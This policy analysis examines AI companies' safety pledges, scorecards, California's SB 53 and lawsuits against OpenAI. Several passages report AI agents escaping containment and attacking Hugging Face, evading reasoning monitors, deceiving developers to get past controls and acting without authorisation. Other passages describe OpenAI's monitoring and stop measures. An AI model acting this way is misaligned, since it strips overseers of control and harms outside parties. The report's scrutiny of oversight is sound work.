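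Two of the researchers scored every question separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, which the team called substantial agreement. Two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the scores, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

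The promise to limit access to model weights shows how the scoring worked. Anthropic got 0 because, although its Responsible Scaling Policy described tools for managing access, the researchers found no specific statement that it restricted access to the weights. That score does not mean that every employee could copy its models. Amazon also got 0, because the researchers found nothing relevant. OpenAI got 1 because it described a secure research environment with controls on access.

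The mean score across the 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The mean scores for the eight commitments varied even more than the company scores.

| Commitment | Mean score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got full marks |
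| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported their models' capabilities |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every kind of risk listed |
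| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The mean score for protecting model weights depends on the score for Palantir, a data analysis company. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the companies that scored zero, and their abstract gives the mean as 17%. Their detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which produces the 23% they report in their results. Whichever score is wrong, the overall mean still rounds to 53% and protecting model weights still ranks last.

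The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and information sharing, scored 74% on average, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers awarded two of the 30 points largely on the basis of membership. Those points were for sharing information with other companies and for having a forum that shares information about risks. Together they are worth about seven percentage points, so they don't explain most of the gap.

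### Disclosure and conduct

A score of 53% means that researchers could find published evidence for about half of what the companies had promised, not that the companies kept 53% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, the same as one that left them unprotected.

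The method can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues knew this, but to treat all companies alike, they credited any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct contradicted it.

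Companies could also score points for products they didn't make. Anthropic got all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images because it produced neither. A company that made only text models could have scored 13% without publishing anything. Apple's total score was also 13%, but it did make models that generate sound and images, and it got none of those four points.

The researchers have a reasonable defence for using only the companies' own documents. One stated purpose of the commitments was to earn public trust, and the companies had often spoken in favour of transparency. The method also gave each company control over its score. The researchers acknowledged that companies might have kept promises without publishing proof, and that full openness about security could weaken it. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators on model weights, which suggested to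 the researchers that the others could disclose more without making theft easier.

A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some pledges than for others. A reward scheme for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so a company that hasn't published one probably hasn't kept that promise. Wang and colleagues found the low scores on this pledge especially surprising for that reason. A zero for access to model weights is much weaker evidence, because a company has no comparable need to publicize its internal permissions.

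Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the companies about their commitments in 2024, on the first anniversary, and six of the first seven signatories replied. She found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues largely agreed with her. Both relied on what companies chose to tell them, so their agreement isn't proof of how the companies behaved.

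Neither approach can show what a company would have done without the pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. According to the researchers, the early signatories scored higher because their business was already closer to what the pledge required.

### OpenAI's report on itself

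In February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a seven-page report on its pledges from the earlier summits. It describes the Preparedness Framework, the board committee that can delay a release, and agreements under which American and British government institutes had tested o1. It also lists outside testers, system cards, rewards for reporting flaws, and grants. Much of this is specific and comes with links, so readers can confirm that the work took place.

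But OpenAI organised the report by its own activities rather than listing the Seoul promises one by one and saying which it had met. It acknowledged no failure. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it, so readers can at least see any commitment for which it reports no action. Wang and colleagues recommended the page as a model but did not accept it as proof that Anthropic had kept its commitments.

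OpenAI wrote in its report that its system cards cover "limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use", which is almost exactly what the companies had promised to report in the 2023 White House text. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence ended about five weeks earlier, had judged that OpenAI failed on both reporting limitations and reporting appropriate uses. They counted a limitation only if it was specific to the model rather than true of AI generally. OpenAI may have used a looser standard, and the pledge does not specify which standard applies.

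OpenAI also wrote that it had invested in "insider threat safeguards". It had not received the point on the indicator for a programme to detect insider threats. A more detailed statement might have earned it that point without any change in its security.

The report's most useful statement is OpenAI's promise to publish a system card for Deep Research "before we expand access". OpenAI had just launched the tool for some subscribers. It kept its promise by publishing the card later that month, when it opened the tool to more customers. The wording had also allowed it to sell the tool for about three weeks without a card.

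In another statement, published in February, OpenAI repeated its old rule against releasing models above medium risk, but it dropped the rule in April. OpenAI had said in the February report that a revision was coming, so it did not mislead anyone, but a government that relied on the report would soon have had outdated information.

### Later scorecards

The companies' promises in Seoul led to more safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, but the frameworks' effect is uncertain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would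 have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did.

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts gave each company a letter grade in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

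Anthropic scored highest in the AI Safety Index, with 2.66 out of 4 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the index suggests that companies are better at publishing information than at preparing for catastrophe. Information sharing was the only area in which no company failed, and the best grade there was B+. In existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control, the best grade was D+ and six of the nine companies failed.

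Rankings like these can differ without any being wrong. IBM came first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and seventh among the 16 companies in the White House study, and it is not included in the AI Safety Index. The Transparency Index scores companies on disclosure, whether or not they have promised it. IBM does well on disclosure, but it had published much less evidence of red-teaming or protecting its weights.

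The same scores can produce different rankings depending on how they are weighted. In the White House study, Google beats Microsoft by 77% to 73% if every indicator counts equally. Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% if every commitment counts equally, because public reporting, which has seven indicators, no longer counts for more than the other commitments. Neither weighting is obviously better.

The AI Safety Index's grades also depend on its reviewers' judgement and are affected by its survey. According to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), five companies answered the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition, and a company that answers may look better than one with similar practices that does not. Between that edition and the next, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while the list grew by one company.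 The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, has campaigned for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, and several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger regulation. This is a reason to read their grades for existential safety as informed opinion, although enough of the evidence is public for others to dispute the grades.

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

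All four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. I expect most people who heard the promise in 2024 would see the retreat as a breach.

The Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks are intolerable, so a company that loosens its own thresholds can still claim to be keeping its promise.

### What happened in the chemical industry

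Chemical companies made voluntary pledges long before AI companies did. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. They assessed their own progress, and in the early years no outsider had to verify their reports. Nor did the association expel members for falling short in those years.

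In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the programme improved faster than companies outside it. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law required factories to file with the government, so they did not have to rely on what members published about themselves. Their data covered more than 3,000 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

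King and Lenox found evidence that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, improved more slowly than nonmembers. They also found evidence that companies with dirtier plants than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Emissions were falling across the industry at the time, so a member could truthfully advertise a reduction that Responsible Care had not caused.

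The result counted against the optimistic theory that companies regulating themselves will pick up good habits from meeting regularly, help each other and shame the laggards. King and Lenox thought opportunism had been stronger than these influences. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little, and without penalties the others had no effective way to stop it. Trump's expectation that AI companies will police each other rests on the same theory.

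Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that King and Lenox could not measure. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

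The comparison with AI has limits. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public, so a small member could fail to act on its pledge without anyone noticing. Six famous companies signed the 2026 accord, and journalists, researchers and competitors watch them all. The accord also calls for an outside auditor from the start. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory only after the years that King and Lenox studied, so their results don't show how a programme with auditors would perform.

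The harms differ too. Factories release chemicals every day, and the quantities show whether a company is improving. The AI pledges are mostly meant to prevent rare disasters, and a careless company may go years without one.

Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for AI now. Almost every leading American developer has signed at least one of the pledges, which leaves few companies to compare them with. More importantly, researchers have no equivalent of the emissions reports, which measure harm in a standard way and are mandatory for signers and non-signers alike.

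## When a safety statement can be enforced in law

Until 2026, an American AI company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets the state sue large developers that fail to follow their published frameworks. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors also apply to safety statements, and the states that sued OpenAI in 2026 relied mainly on those.

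### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which it calls frontier models. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses only catastrophic risk, so it does not cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

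The table gives the main duties, based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Continuous, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a basic report on a new or substantially modified model, including its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | No later than the release |
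| Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large developers | No later than the release |
| Send the state a confidential summary of risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

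The law requires the largest developers to publish safety information on launch day, and a company can put the release report in its system card. Critics therefore can't treat the date alone as a sign of public relations.

The deadline depends on what counts as a release. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, but not when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon was therefore on time only if the cybersecurity partners with early access were mainly evaluating the model rather than using it. The dispute over Google's Deep Think update would raise a similar problem, because each company describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified".

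The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than that of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, including statements outside the company's compliance framework. If OpenAI announced that it was following its Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the announcement could break the law even though the voluntary framework is not binding. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

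The exception could have mattered in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. OpenAI's reply to Fortune (2026) relied partly on the "ambiguous" wording of its framework. That defence might work quite well in court, because a company has a better claim to good faith if it reasonably misread an unclear rule than if it ignored a clear one.

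Only California's attorney general can sue under these provisions. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. At the rate Anthropic was earning revenue at the end of October, it would make that much in about six and a half minutes. Several violations would cost more, but the law doesn't specify whether to count them by model, by document or by day. Bad publicity and having to hand over internal records would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

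The attorney general also needs a way to find out about violations. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report their company to the state. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The rules on reporting incidents are weaker, because most of the incidents a company must report involve death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to be reported only if the models had deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

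### The missing risk tiers

On 14 September 2026, 11 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a compliance framework published in May. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project read the framework as a promise to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group found no tiers, and no sections for the categories, in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra.

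OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead and rated Astra "Critical" for hacking. But the Midas Project pointed out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had recently been warning the public about. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought SB 53 required very little of companies. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," he said, and they only had to follow the rules they chose.

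OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings in system cards and frameworks. The company has to comply with its newer compliance framework, because it calls the document "our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. OpenAI's statement that the framework explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements" makes it sound like a commentary.

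The framework's wording is softer than the Midas Project's summary of it. OpenAI wrote that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", described most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and set no tiers for manipulation. It also wrote that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which supports the Midas Project's reading. But it never clearly promised to publish a model's tier. For hacking, the omission hardly matters, because the highest tier closely matches the Critical rating that OpenAI did publish.

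Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. The company wrote in the framework, without qualification, that it currently estimates how likely and how severe such harm is. SB 53 requires a summary of each assessment made under the framework, and of its results, by the day of release. Readers should therefore be able to find the estimate for Astra if OpenAI made one; otherwise, OpenAI has to show that the framework allowed the omission. OpenAI could answer that the law doesn't prescribe headings, and that the Astra card covers much of the subject under other headings by reporting tests of whether the model evades monitoring.

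A tier for Astra would still have been informative. OpenAI's second loss-of-control tier describes a model that can "reliably evade detection", including by systems that read its reasoning. At the launch, OpenAI disclosed that Astra sometimes evaded such systems when testers told it to. OpenAI was in the best position to judge whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably", but readers of the card can't tell whether it made that judgement.

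California has not announced a penalty over the missing tiers. At the end of September, the state served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said the state was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. In *Rob Bonta*, Cheng (2026) quoted Bonta as saying his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but the laws named on the first page of his complaint were much older than SB 53.

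### Deceiving customers

Every American state has a law against deceptive business practices. A state usually has to prove that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important to their decision. It often doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. The Arizona law, for example, applies whether or not anyone was deceived or harmed.

Specific claims carry more legal risk than boasts. A court might dismiss OpenAI's claim that Astra is the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" as ordinary sales talk. The statement that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test is riskier because someone with the test records could show it to be false. Even if it is true, a state could argue that it misleads customers who don't know how the test related to Astra's training.

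Timing can matter here too, because Arizona's law covers deception in connection with the sale or advertisement of goods and services. A state can more easily show that connection if the company published its safety statement beside the prices on the day the product went on sale. The company might reply that it was contributing to a public debate, and the American constitution protects that kind of speech more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument when a Californian sued it over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court ruled that the statements could count as commercial speech even though Nike had made them in press releases and letters. The parties settled before any court had decided whether the statements were false.

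Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The state accused the company and Sam Altman personally of launching ChatGPT deceptively and disregarding safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records.

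In mid-October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. Most of their allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on users, such as claims that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages suicide. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accused the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. They say OpenAI could have foreseen the harm to teenagers and the harm from models that attack other companies, but put profit first.

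To win on the testing claim, the states will probably have to identify what OpenAI told the public, show what an ordinary user would have understood by it, and prove that the testing fell short. The last step is difficult because there is no agreed standard for adequate AI testing. It is easier to prove that a specific feature doesn't work as described. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, had reported the week before that some protections in the teen version of ChatGPT didn't work as intended.

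In response, OpenAI told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that its teen version reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that outside experts review its policies. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity. On the attacks by its models, it said it was reviewing other cases of misbehaviour and had found nothing close to the July incident. It wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

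These replies are more relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe than to whether OpenAI misled anyone about its safety. OpenAI introduced the teen version in August, and all the allegations may concern earlier events. If so, the teen version could persuade a court not to order further changes, but it would not make an earlier statement true. A case like this can also cost far more than a penalty under SB 53. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims from nearly every state that its social media platforms harmed young users.

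### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over how the company tested its models. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

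The state claims in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret because a loss of control could be anything from a brief, harmless internet connection to another Hugging Face attack. The state also says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with published material and a few dozen redacted messages.

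OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said the company took misaligned models seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If other developers had the same problem despite taking reasonable care, that might help OpenAI against the charge of recklessness, but it is no defence against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

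Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they offer more remedies. SB 53 provides only for fines, while under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws a court can also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. SB 53 leaves those remedies in place. The court is also a forum, in Bovens's sense, that can itself impose consequences on OpenAI. It has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

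### Deceiving investors

If a company lists its shares, investors can also sue it under American securities law. People who bought shares issued in the listing can sue over an important false or misleading statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. People who buy later can sue over other public statements, including blog posts, but they must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their loss. Government regulators can bring cases too.

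These rules have applied to Anthropic's safety announcements since 19 November. Amodei's essay of 30 November contained a factual claim about the six-week delay to pretraining. There is no evidence that the claim was false, but investors who had relied on it could have sued if it was and the share price had fallen when the truth came out. It would be much harder to sue over his remark that "we hope to formalize" the steps over time. Listed companies therefore have a reason to be accurate about what they have done and to describe their plans as hopes.

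Warning investors about a danger gives a company some protection. But American courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as something that might happen when it already has. A company could therefore mislead investors if it warned in its prospectus that models might escape control without mentioning that some already had.

Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If a company understates a risk to the public and its share price never falls, its investors have no losses to recover.

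### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois requires an independent audit every year. All three laws require companies to report incidents, but LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep. Without that evidence, it may be impossible to check whether a report is true.

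The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. A company that follows the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models, but it only has to publish a summary of its framework, and only if necessary. The public may therefore learn less than it would from a good system card, but the regulator learns more and can ask questions. The European Commission can fine a developer under the Act up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

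The code also requires companies to keep their reports up to date. OpenAI says in its framework that it will revise a report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. At the pace of releases in 2026, that exception could apply often.

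### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own rules but doesn't require the rules to be demanding, so the safest response is to promise little. Phrases like "where appropriate and practicable" make a breach hard to prove, and a company can keep its more detailed promises in a separate, voluntary document, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Gallagher argues that companies both write the "largely inadequate" standards and judge whether they have met them.

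The order of events at OpenAI fits this theory. In February, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI published a separate compliance framework with looser wording. But it also wrote the new document for the EU's code, so it may have had other reasons.

Companies weaken promises that have no legal force, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 probably makes the most difference to companies that would otherwise publish almost nothing. A large developer that released a model with only a draft framework, as xAI did with Grok 4, could now face a penalty.

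A stricter law could set the standards itself, but they might be the wrong ones. If California had written something like xAI's limit on lying into law, every developer might have spent years training models to pass a poor test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report defends SB 53's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it.

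One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at Anthropic, and another works at the California office that receives companies' incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has since joined OpenAI. Before joining, he proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, should certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers cause by misusing a model.

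Unlike SB 53, Ball's proposal would give companies a reason to accept demanding standards. It would also remove some of the lawsuits that put pressure on them now. Its value depends on how strict the certifiers are, and if developers can choose among several, they may choose the most lenient.

Flexible rules depend on someone outside the company being able to check whether it follows them, and SB 53 is weakest here. It requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to use any. The Carnegie report says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law. Audits like those in Illinois would help, but even a good auditor can do little with a vague rule. An auditor checking whether OpenAI had used risk tiers "where appropriate and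 practicable" would mostly be checking OpenAI's opinion of what was practicable.

California could require companies to be more specific without writing their safety standards. For example, it could require each release report to list every risk category in the company's framework, with either the assessment result or the reason there is none. OpenAI would have had to add only four lines to the Astra card, and readers would know whether it had assessed the model for loss of control.

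## Eight questions to ask of a safety announcement, tried on one case

Without a rule like that, readers have to work out for themselves what a safety announcement commits a company to. They can do most of this by asking eight questions about each promise in it:

1. What must the company now do that it was free not to do? A company that describes its existing practice, or repeats a rule it already had, has promised nothing new.
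2. Could an outsider tell whether it was done? If not, a broken promise looks the same as a kept one.
3. By when? A promise without a date can never be late.
4. What does keeping it cost? Careless companies also make promises that cost them nothing.
5. Who checks, and can they publish freely? A company that controls the checker's report can remove the findings that matter most.
6. What follows if it is broken? If nothing does, the company risks only its reputation.
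7. Can the company change it alone? A company that can rewrite a rule has no need to break it.
8. Did it keep the last such promise? The company's record is often the only evidence available on the day of the announcement.

OpenAI's conduct from August to November 2026 is a good test case for these questions because the company made several promises in quick succession and soon had to act on some of them.

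### From the August pause to November

OpenAI paused training twice in these months, each time after its models had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. The main events were:

- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which had the news first, noted that the Preparedness Framework already required the slowdown.
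- **18 August:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold. OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.
- **21 August:** OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.
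- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted its largest training run, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's move away from full nonprofit control.
- **1 September:** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. It released Astra two days later.
- **12 September:** Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.
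- **20 September to 1 October:** OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **16 November:** OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess its work from the inside.
- **18 November:** OpenAI published a long account of its safeguards, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, in the same month that it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

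The request to California and Altman's promise both came within two weeks of Astra's release. Both training-pause announcements fell outside that period, the August one by only two days. So the acts that burdened OpenAI most were not the ones closest to the launch, although two pauses are too few to show a pattern.

### Three promises compared

One announcement can contain both strong and weak promises, so the table judges a single promise from each of three.

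The August promise is to revise the Preparedness Framework. In the September promise, OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The November promise comes from OpenAI's account of its safeguards, in which OpenAI said that it trains its most advanced models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

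For every question, "met" means the answer makes the promise stronger. On the question about cost, it means keeping the promise is expensive, and on the one about changes, it would mean the company needs someone else's consent to change the promise.

| Question | August: revise the framework | September: no training without new safeguards | November: offline training and a 35-second stop |
|---|---|---|---|
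| What is new? | Partly met: OpenAI must produce new rules, but it did not say how strict | Partly met: training had to stay off, but the framework already required safeguards while developing a Critical model | Partly met: mostly current practice, plus a safety review before each wider use |
| Could an outsider tell? | Met: the framework is public | Not met: outsiders can't see what OpenAI's computers are running | Partly met: the figure is exact, but only someone inside can time it |
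| By when? | Not met: no date | Partly met: a condition instead of a date, and OpenAI judged the condition | Met: already in force |
| What does it cost? | Cannot be known: it depends on how strict the new rules are | Met: 11 days without its most advanced training | Met: rebuilt research systems and constant monitoring |
| Who checks, and can they publish? | Partly met: anyone can compare the versions, but OpenAI named no reviewer | Not met: OpenAI judged its own confidence | Partly met: outside assessors study some safeguards, with limits on what they publish |
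| What if it is broken? | Not met: no penalty for delay | Partly met: no penalty for resuming early, but a false claim of a pause could violate SB 53 | Partly met: OpenAI investigates failures, and a misleading account could violate SB 53 |
| Does a change need outside consent? | Not met: OpenAI can postpone or drop the revision | Not met: OpenAI chose when to resume | Not met: OpenAI can change the systems and the policy |
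| Did it keep the last such promise? | Not met: OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Cannot be known: outsiders haven't seen the evidence that ended the August hold | Not met: staff took far longer than 30 minutes to stop flagged work in September |

Counting the marks would be misleading because some answers matter more than others. The August promise is the weakest of the three. Anyone could see if OpenAI had kept it, but it has no date, so nobody can show that OpenAI has broken it. The September pause was a real sacrifice, but outsiders had to take it on trust. The November promise is the most precise. The main reasons to doubt it are OpenAI's record and the fact that nobody outside the company can time a stop and publish the result.

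### What OpenAI gave up

Monitoring is the clearest continuing burden. Before August, OpenAI's monitors did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools, and they did not run on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI required them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

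OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, or roughly one sixth of the combined total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high because OpenAI's figure leaves out the computing power that training uses for other purposes. The monitoring is still a large recurring expense, and a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass it directly to customers.

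The August measures also delayed research. OpenAI stopped some of its models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. On 18 August a "significant number" of Astra training jobs and evaluations were still waiting for systems that met the new security standard. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to those systems first, which is some evidence of its priorities.

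In September the company also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, where it would presumably have liked to show a new model.

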